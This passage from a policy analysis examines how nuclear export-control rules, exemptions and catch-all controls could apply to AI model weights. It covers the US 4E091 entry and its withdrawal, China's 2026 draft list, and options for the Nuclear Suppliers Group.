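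The scope of the British rule is unclear. An employee who posts a pump manual breaches the company's confidence, which may not be a statutory offence. But if the manual contains controlled technology and people abroad can read it, the posting may also breach export law. On that view, an unlicensed upload could never put controlled technology in the public domain. Unless the government means only lawful publication, this conflicts with the other British guidance, which says that a licence is no longer needed once the technology is published.

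The group's definition does not mention lawfulness, so a government could side with either the French developer or the owner of the leaked drawing. If it sides with the owner, its licensing officers will have to control, perhaps for decades, copies of a file that anyone can obtain.

### Whether a model release is basic research

A developer that could not use the public-domain exemption might instead claim the exemption for basic scientific research. That claim would be hard to make for a general-purpose model, because companies build such models mainly for people to use. The exemption also would not help in the European Union if officials classified the weights as software, because the European Commission treats it as covering only listed technology.

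European and British officials use the Technology Readiness Level as a rough guide to what counts as basic research. NASA devised the scale for space technology, and it runs from 1 for basic principles to 9 for a proven working system. The European Commission generally accepts results from levels 1 and 2 as basic research, decides levels 3 and 4 case by case, and excludes anything higher. British guidance suggests levels of about 1 to 3. A model that millions of people already use would be near the top of the scale.

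A university group might have a better claim to the basic-research exemption if it trained a small model only to learn why networks memorise some sentences and forget others. The Nuclear Suppliers Group defines basic research as work done "principally" to add to human knowledge, but the UK government's wording is "solely", so a project with even a modest practical aim could lose its exemption in the UK. The Commission also regards industry funding as a warning sign, especially if the sponsor can review the results or keep exclusive use of them for a time.

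A study of a model's nuclear knowledge is easier to defend. Suppose researchers give an open-weight model a thousand questions from published reactor engineering courses and report its score. Their report would contain general facts about the model but no specific information about a listed item, so it probably wouldn't need an exemption. If they planned to publish only in a scientific journal, that would count in favour of treating the work as basic research under British guidance.

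An appendix could change this if it printed a maintenance procedure that the model had reproduced from an unpublished manual. The researchers would then be publishing the manufacturer's technology along with their own findings. The manufacturer wrote the procedure to keep a pump running, and the researchers' scientific purpose does not make it basic research. They could report that the model reproduced the procedure, and how often, without printing it.

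Government testing fits the basic-research exemption less well, because officials who test a model to decide whether it is safe to release have a practical aim, even if they use the same questions as the university group. The limits may also tighten. The University of Manchester's *What can be exempt from export controls?* tells staff that the British government is no longer satisfied with a low technology readiness level as the test for basic research, and that universities are also discussing the public-domain exemption with the government.

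### A catch-all control without a recipient

The public-domain exemption may not protect against the catch-all control. The European Commission says that such exemptions apply only to listed items, and the University of Cambridge tells researchers that these exemptions do not override controls on weapons of mass destruction. In Europe, at least, this weakens the argument that publishing a model exempts it from every nuclear control.

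The catch-all control depends on information about the recipient, so in practice it can do little about a public download. A developer that publishes weights does not know who will download them, and many copies will come from other people's websites.

Suppose officials tell a developer that a weapons laboratory plans to download its next model. If the developer publishes the weights, it cannot keep them from the laboratory. It could block the laboratory's network addresses, but the staff could use another connection or get a copy from someone else. The government could try to treat the whole release as a transfer to the laboratory, since the control covers any item that "may be intended" for a weapons programme. But the same reasoning would let it stop the release of a free spreadsheet program, which weapons engineers may also find useful.

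If the laboratory asks for the weights by email, a developer that knows what the laboratory does needs a licence to send them, at least where officials read the exemption as the Commission does. But the laboratory can download the identical file from a public website, so the licence requirement looks pointless for the weights. It looks less pointless for anything the developer would add, such as advice on running them.

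### An open-weight model adapted for a client

Many companies train an open-weight model further for a particular job. Even if the original weights are public, the adapted weights are not public until somebody publishes them. Suppose an engineering consultancy in Manchester uses a foreign power station's unpublished manuals to train an open-weight model to help maintain the station's coolant pumps, then sends the station the adapted weights.

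The consultancy cannot rely on the original model's publication. If the new weights record a maintenance procedure, they contain technology that is not public. An official could also say that the consultancy had "especially prepared" the model as software for a Trigger List item. It makes no difference that the manuals came from the client. According to *Exporting military or dual-use technology*, a person in Britain needs a licence to transfer controlled technology overseas even if they brought it in from abroad.

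Some methods of further training store the changes in a small separate file, called an adapter, which the user loads together with the original weights. The consultancy could then send only the adapter, and the station could download the original weights itself. The controls would still apply to the adapter, because it contains what the consultancy added, but sending it separately would make clear which file needs the licence.

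Unlike a public release, this transfer lets a licensing officer identify the client, ask where and how it will use the model, and set conditions. The contract shows what the consultancy designed the model to do. The catch-all control also works here, because the consultancy is likely to learn if the client intends to use the model for weapons.

The developer of the original model would normally have no part in this. It gave the consultancy the same file it gave everyone else and may never hear of the power station. If the station's engineers adapt the free model on their own computers, using their own manuals, no controlled technology or software needs to cross a border.

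### The dispute over narrowing the exemption

The strongest argument for requiring developers to get permission before publishing model weights is that nobody can undo a release. The public-domain exemption places the fewest restrictions on the kind of transfer that is hardest to reverse. When a supplier sells a dual-use item to a country that does not follow the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, the supplier's government should obtain a promise that the buyer will not pass the item on without consent. If the buyer breaks that promise, officials can stop further sales. A developer that publishes weights obtains no such promise and cannot retrieve the file.

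The European Commission and the US State Department try to deal with this by applying controls before the first release, as the Dutch government did when it required a licence for Fouchier's paper. None of them proposes pursuing everyone who copies the material afterwards.

Universities would bear much of the burden of a stricter rule. Research Professional News' *Universities must screen data, preprints and papers on sensitive technologies before sharing* reported on the Commission's guidance in 2021 and warned that universities could face penalties if their researchers' papers revealed technical details of sensitive technologies. A reactor physicist can read a manuscript and mark the doubtful paragraphs, but a research group that publishes a model would have to search its training data, which may run to billions of pages.

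Supporters of open release also stress its benefits. NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications policy, reported in 2024 that widely available weights bring many benefits as well as risks, and recommended monitoring them instead of restricting them. The Bureau of Industry and Security added a control on model weights in January 2025 that covered only certain advanced closed-weight models. Brockmann, in the SIPRI analysis, accepts that export controls have a role but wants governments to publish guidance on when a model counts as required technology or specially designed software.

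Guidance telling developers to check their training data for unpublished documents about listed items before they release a model would be a more useful first step than rewriting the exemption. Changing the Nuclear Suppliers Group's definition of "in the public domain" would need the consent of all 48 governments, and the new definition would have to distinguish weights from other published files without bringing textbooks and reactor codes back under control. Even then, the change would affect few models, since weights that contain no technology for a listed item do not depend on the exemption. A company that trains on its own manuals could check them in an afternoon. A developer that trained on much of the web could not search its data completely, but it could look for known leaks and documents marked confidential.

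A new definition or better guidance would not affect weights that people have already downloaded. A stricter rule in one country would also not stop a developer elsewhere from publishing a similar model. Engineers in the country with the stricter rule could download that model without violating these controls, which do not restrict imports.

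## From the 2025 US rule to China's 2026 draft: attempts to list AI models

The United States and China have each tried to put AI models on a national control list by name. The US government withdrew its entry before any developer had to comply, and China's list was still a draft in early December 2026. Neither measure is based on a nuclear list, and the nuclear supplier groups' recent amendments concern hardware.

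### An entry for the weights of closed models

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-licensing agency, issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which mainly set licensing terms for AI chips. The rule also added entry 4E091 for the weights of certain advanced closed models, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025).

The entry's number contains an E, which marks technology on the US list as it does on the British one, so BIS treated weights as technology. This supports the view that a file of weights can be a form of recorded information. It is weaker support for the view that the Nuclear Suppliers Group's definition covers weights, because BIS listed them in their own right, and an exporter would not have had to ask which listed item, such as a pump or window, they were for. The new entry also suggests that officials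 did not think existing entries clearly covered general-purpose weights, though agencies sometimes add an entry only to remove doubt.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which repealed the rule, gives "Regional Stability" as the legal basis for the worldwide licence requirement. US regulations treat this as a separate ground from nuclear non-proliferation. The concerns in the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) included cyberattacks and mass surveillance.

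BIS set the threshold by the amount of computing used in training. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the entry covered models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations (single steps of arithmetic). Any further training counted towards the total.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text. A model with 400 billion weights trained on 40 trillion tokens would need 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³), or 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the threshold. Another two trillion tokens would put it over.

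Suppose the pump company trains this model further on its unpublished manuals, which come to about ten million tokens. That adds 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, about a four-millionth of the threshold, so the model stays outside the entry. Yet this further training might bring the model under the nuclear definition of technology. A computing threshold depends only on the size of the training run, whatever the training data contain.

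Entry 4E091 did not cover open-weight models (those whose weights are published), so they needed no license under it, however much computing their developers had used.

### Withdrawal and a control on computing power

Developers had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Three days before the deadline, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule, which US allies and AI companies had strongly opposed, according to *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Entry 4E091 stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, and Morrison Foerster notes that it was unclear which parts of the rule still applied during that time. BIS formally removed the entry on 19 November 2026. It stated that it had never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, so no licensing decisions show how officials would have applied 4E091.

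Model weights can still fall under other US controls after the repeal. If a model's weights record an unpublished production drawing for a listed shielding window, an official could treat them as technology for that window. BIS might also try again to control a single developer's models by letter, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026.

The November rule controls computing power in data centres that serve companies based in China, Macau and countries under a US arms embargo. It has no new entry for model weights. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of the chips' combined capacity. Operators must add together the capacity of data centres they have linked to work as one. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

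BIS gave several reasons for the rule, including the risk that advanced AI could help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. But the threshold depends on the capacity of the chips, not on what a company uses them to train. A company could train an existing model on a few hundred nuclear manuals with far less computing than the rule covers.

Both rules are part of the Commerce Department's regulations, and neither changes Part 810, the Energy Department's rule on nuclear technology. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Claude for misuse, but those tests did not determine whether a model needs an export licence. The Energy Department could control a model without waiting for an international agreement, as its 2023 decision on the SCALE codes showed. It would have to establish that the weights or the developer's help contributed, at least indirectly, to a nuclear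 activity that Part 810 covers. Published weights would probably fall under the same exclusion as OpenMC.

### Training a model for a weapons programme

On 13 May 2025, the day after it announced the withdrawal, BIS issued a notice to exporters, the *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The notice instead applied existing catch-all rules to the training of AI models. These rules may require a licence when somebody knows that a model will serve a programme for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

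Suppose a company based in a country under a US arms embargo rents computing power from a data centre abroad to train a model for a laboratory that develops nuclear weapons. A US supplier that knows about the project may need a licence to sell chips to the data centre. If the data centre already has the chips, it may need a licence to use them for this work. An American engineer may need one to help with the training. None of them can avoid the requirement by deliberately not finding out what the model is for.

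WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) points out that the guidance has a legal effect even though it is not a regulation. It gives exporters "knowledge" that can trigger a licence requirement, so a company that overlooks the warning signs in it will find it harder to plead ignorance. BIS also warned that it could add a foreign company to the Entity List, which restricts access to US goods, even if the company had not broken US export rules.

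This guidance comes closer to the nuclear guidelines than 4E091 did. Under paragraph 5 of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use guidelines, an unlisted item can need a licence because of its intended use, and BIS applies similar reasoning to chips and services. In the BIS statement, however, the chips and services are what is exported, and the model is the purpose of the export. A licence requirement for the chips would not settle whether the finished weights are technology or software.

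The statement is also narrower than paragraph 5. It concerns only training for companies based in arms-embargoed countries or Macau, and it requires knowledge of the purpose. Paragraph 5 applies to recipients anywhere and extends to items that "may be intended" for a nuclear explosive activity. The statement describes training as feeding data into a model to improve its performance, so it does not directly address a laboratory that only runs a finished model. The ordinary catch-all rules would have to cover that case.

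### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models, AI agents and computing clusters. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). One stated aim is to prevent misuse.

The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. For example, it applies when a Chinese developer installs a restricted model in a Brazilian data centre, but not when a user in Brazil sends questions to the same model on a server in China. The US Commerce Department took the opposite view of remote access in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic, treating network access to two Claude models as a release of the models themselves.

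Although China's draft excludes network access, a model's answers may still need a licence. As a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, China has committed to controlling technology for listed nuclear items. If a model in China sent a foreign user an unpublished production drawing for a shielding window, the answer would contain such technology. Chinese officials would have to decide the case under their nuclear export rules.

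The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and it offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. A developer might therefore need a simplified licence to first publish a restricted model's weights, while anyone who shared them afterwards could rely on the exemption. If so, China's position would resemble the European Commission's view that the public-domain exemption covers only what is already public. China's approach would still be easier on developers, because the Commission advises researchers to seek an individual licence.

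Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register exports of technologies on the draft list in advance, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Like 4E091, the draft lists AI technologies directly, so an official does not have to connect a model with a reactor part or a machine tool. Registration therefore does not help determine which models contain nuclear technology.

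### The supplier groups' record on AI

The Zangger Committee's latest amendment, from November 2025, concerns heavy water and deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen in heavy water. According to the committee's paper in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, exports of either are now controlled only if they are for use in a nuclear reactor. The committee also updated its text on heavy water plants.

This is typical of the committee's work. Since 1978 it has added detail on centrifuges, reprocessing equipment, valves and neutron detectors, and in 1994 it substantially changed the entry for primary coolant pumps. As early as 1985, parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons asked for further improvements to the list to reflect advances in technology. But their request concerned a list of materials and equipment, so it gives the committee little basis for adding a computer file.

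The Nuclear Suppliers Group could go further, but its description of itself, which the IAEA circulated in May 2026, does not mention AI. Its closest reference is to the question about "new and emerging technologies" that members may put to their technical experts. Tropepi's report to the treaty's review conference that month on the group's work since 2022 did not mention AI either. That work included a workshop with industry and a five-year review of enrichment technology, which ended without changes to the relevant guidelines. In 2025 the group also completed a review of its good-practice paper on intangible transfers.

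These documents show that the group had not announced any decision on AI models by May 2026. Members could have discussed AI without the documents mentioning it, because the group keeps its meetings confidential and announces only its decisions. Argentina chaired the group for 2025–26, and the group holds its plenary at the end of the chair's term. The 2026 plenary falls at the start of a new three-year publishing cycle, so a change agreed there would probably not appear in the IAEA's consolidated text until about 2029.

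The NPT review conference failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026).

The Australia Group, through which governments coordinate controls on chemical and biological weapons, has discussed AI more openly. It met in Paris from 8 to 12 June 2026. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) reports that the chair's statement covered discussions of the proliferation risks of emerging technologies, including AI, and updates to the group's common control lists. The ministry does not connect those updates with AI. Discussing the risks may lead members to propose a control-list entry, but the discussion itself gives licensing officers no rule to apply.

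### How a model would get onto the Dual-Use List

A government that wanted the Nuclear Suppliers Group to list AI models would first have to persuade the other members in the Consultative Group, which meets between plenaries to discuss the guidelines and lists. The Consultative Group can refer technical questions to the Technical Experts Group, which considers only the questions referred to it and advises on whether to add, delete or update an entry. The experts send their recommendation back to the Consultative Group, which reports to the annual plenary.

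All 48 governments must then agree on the text, and each puts it into national law. The process can produce many changes when members want them. A review that began in 2010 led to 54 agreed amendments by 2013.

What an entry covers determines which list it would go on. For the Trigger List, members ask whether an item is especially designed or prepared for processing, using or producing special fissionable material (plutonium and certain kinds of uranium). A general-purpose model would not meet that test. The Dual-Use List suits a product with many ordinary uses better, but the IAEA circular describes the list's entries as covering only items that are "significant" and "controllable".

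Members would also have to decide what kind of entry to write. Under the group's definition, technology has to relate to a listed item, so they could not simply copy 4E091 into a technology section. They could call weights software, but a file of numbers may not count as a program. The simplest solution might be to name weights in the entry, as the group did when it added "encryption keys/codes" to some software entries. That would avoid the dispute over definitions, but members would still have to specify which weights the entry covers.

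### Choosing something to measure

Recent changes to the Dual-Use List show that drafters usually work with properties that can be checked. In 2025 the Nuclear Suppliers Group amended the entry for turboexpanders by lowering the range of outlet temperatures and adding helium to the gases covered, according to the group's slides. A manufacturer can compare both details with a machine's specifications. Likewise, anyone with the right instruments can check the area, density and thickness of a shielding window. It is less clear what an exporter would check in an AI model.

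The amount of computing used to train a model is fairly easy to calculate from training records, but it is a poor measure of nuclear significance. The threshold in 4E091 would have covered a large closed model that was of little use for reactor work, but not a smaller one trained on pump manuals. A computing threshold also becomes less useful as developers find ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations.

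A test of nuclear knowledge would be closer to the purpose of the list. If the questions came from published engineering courses, though, a high score would mainly show that the model had learned public information. Questions about sensitive matters would reveal more, but they would have to be kept secret, and the group publishes its lists so that exporters and other governments can apply them. A developer could not use a secret test to classify its own model. Governments could run the test themselves, but they would first have to share the questions with one another, and Reitmann reports that members are already less willing to share information.

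Unlike the thickness of a window, a test score also depends on the conditions of the test. The same weights may score higher with a longer prompt, a calculator or access to documents, and further training may raise the score again. An entry based on scores would need fixed rules for these conditions, and a developer would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model.

Governments could use a more specific criterion and list models whose training data included unpublished technical data about a listed item. A company that trained a model on its own manuals would know that the entry applied, but a developer that collected billions of web pages might have no practical way to check whether one contained a leaked drawing, and so could break the rule unknowingly.

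Even a good measure would not settle whether models are "controllable", a word the group's account puts in quotation marks but does not define. On an ordinary reading, governments must be able to identify the item and have some chance of stopping its transfer. They can do this for a closed model that one company holds and supplies to known customers, but they can do little about weights already on many websites, which the public-domain exemption would normally cover anyway.

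The need for consensus adds a political difficulty, because any of the 48 governments, including the United States and China, could block a nuclear entry that conflicted with its national policy. The United States removed its own entry for weights in November 2026, while China was drafting one that excludes network access and technology that is already public. The same governments agreed on turboexpanders in 2025, but no major industry depends on the outlet temperature of those machines.

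### Guidance, a narrow entry or the catch-all control

Governments could instead issue guidance, add a narrower entry or rely on the catch-all control. Guidance would explain the existing categories without expanding them. A narrower entry or the catch-all control would cover different models than a computing threshold would, as four examples show.

| Model | Computing threshold like that of 4E091 | Entry for models trained on controlled documents | Catch-all control |
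|---|---|---|---|
| Pump company's private assistant, built on a modest model | Missed | Covered | Covered only if a nuclear explosive purpose is known or suspected |
| Very large closed general-purpose model | Covered | Covered only if its data included such a document | Covered only if a nuclear explosive purpose is known or suspected |
| Small model built from public documents for a weapons laboratory | Missed | Missed | Covered once the supplier knows or officials inform it |
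| Large open-weight model | Missed | Probably exempt as public | Possibly covered in law, but very hard to apply |

In the SIPRI analysis, Brockmann proposes that governments publish guidance on when they would regard a model as "required" technology or as "specially designed or modified" software. Guidance is the quickest of these options because one government can publish it alone. Guidance on nuclear items could cover whether training a model on a listed pump's manuals makes the model "especially prepared" for the pump, and whether weights count as technology when only the owner of a manual can detect its contents in them.

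Two governments could still publish different guidance, and guidance cannot extend an entry beyond its wording. For example, the Dual-Use List has no software entry for shielding windows, so an official could not use guidance to control a window-design assistant as software. Guidance also would not help a developer that does not know what is in its training data.

Some authors would first change how the Nuclear Suppliers Group reviews technology. Shahwana Binte Sohail, writing for CISS, a research centre in Islamabad, wants the group's members to hold regular technical reviews of AI-enabled research platforms, cloud collaboration and similar tools. The group has experts who could do this, but they currently act only on request. Regular reviews would put AI on the agenda before a crisis. Sohail does not suggest wording for a control-list entry, and the members would still have to agree on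 any changes the experts recommended.

Brockmann also suggests adding specific sensitive AI technologies to the Wassenaar Arrangement or European Union control lists, with measurable parameters that make training data and models easier to classify. The example given is facial recognition. A similarly narrow nuclear entry could cover models trained on unpublished technical data for listed items. Officials could then require a licence without proving that a model's weights had memorised a particular page.

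Such an entry would be most useful for the Dual-Use List, where much specialised software is uncontrolled. If the window company trained a model on its production drawings, the entry would cover the model even if nobody could extract a drawing from it. The entry would make less difference for the pump assistant, since the Trigger List already covers software especially prepared for a listed pump.

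The entry would also control some models that were trained on the documents but learned nothing specific from them, and an exporter could fairly object to that. Drafters could limit the entry to models that reproduce or use the controlled information, but officials would then have to prove what a model had learned, which the entry was meant to make unnecessary.

An entry based on a model's training data would not cover two other kinds of system. A company could keep its manuals in a searchable database and give an ordinary model access to them when needed, without training it on them. A general-purpose model might also work out a new production method from published facts. In both cases, the model's answer could still be technology.

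Brockmann thinks catch-all export controls already cover transfers of AI algorithms, training data and models destined for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and that governments have clear guidance on when to refuse them. Brockmann finds a larger gap in conventional arms, where governments have not agreed which military uses of AI are too dangerous to support, and therefore proposes wider end-use controls for military users in high-risk destinations. BIS already relies on catch-all rules in its May 2025 statement on training.

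Catch-all rules depend on the buyer's purpose, so they do not require a definition of a dangerous model. Members can apply them now, without a new list entry.

But they do not help when a customer hides a weapons purpose well, and officials can seldom apply them to an anonymous download. A government might also need a broader national rule to stop a company from selling an unlisted model for running a fuel-cycle plant outside IAEA safeguards, unless officials could link the plant to a nuclear explosive.
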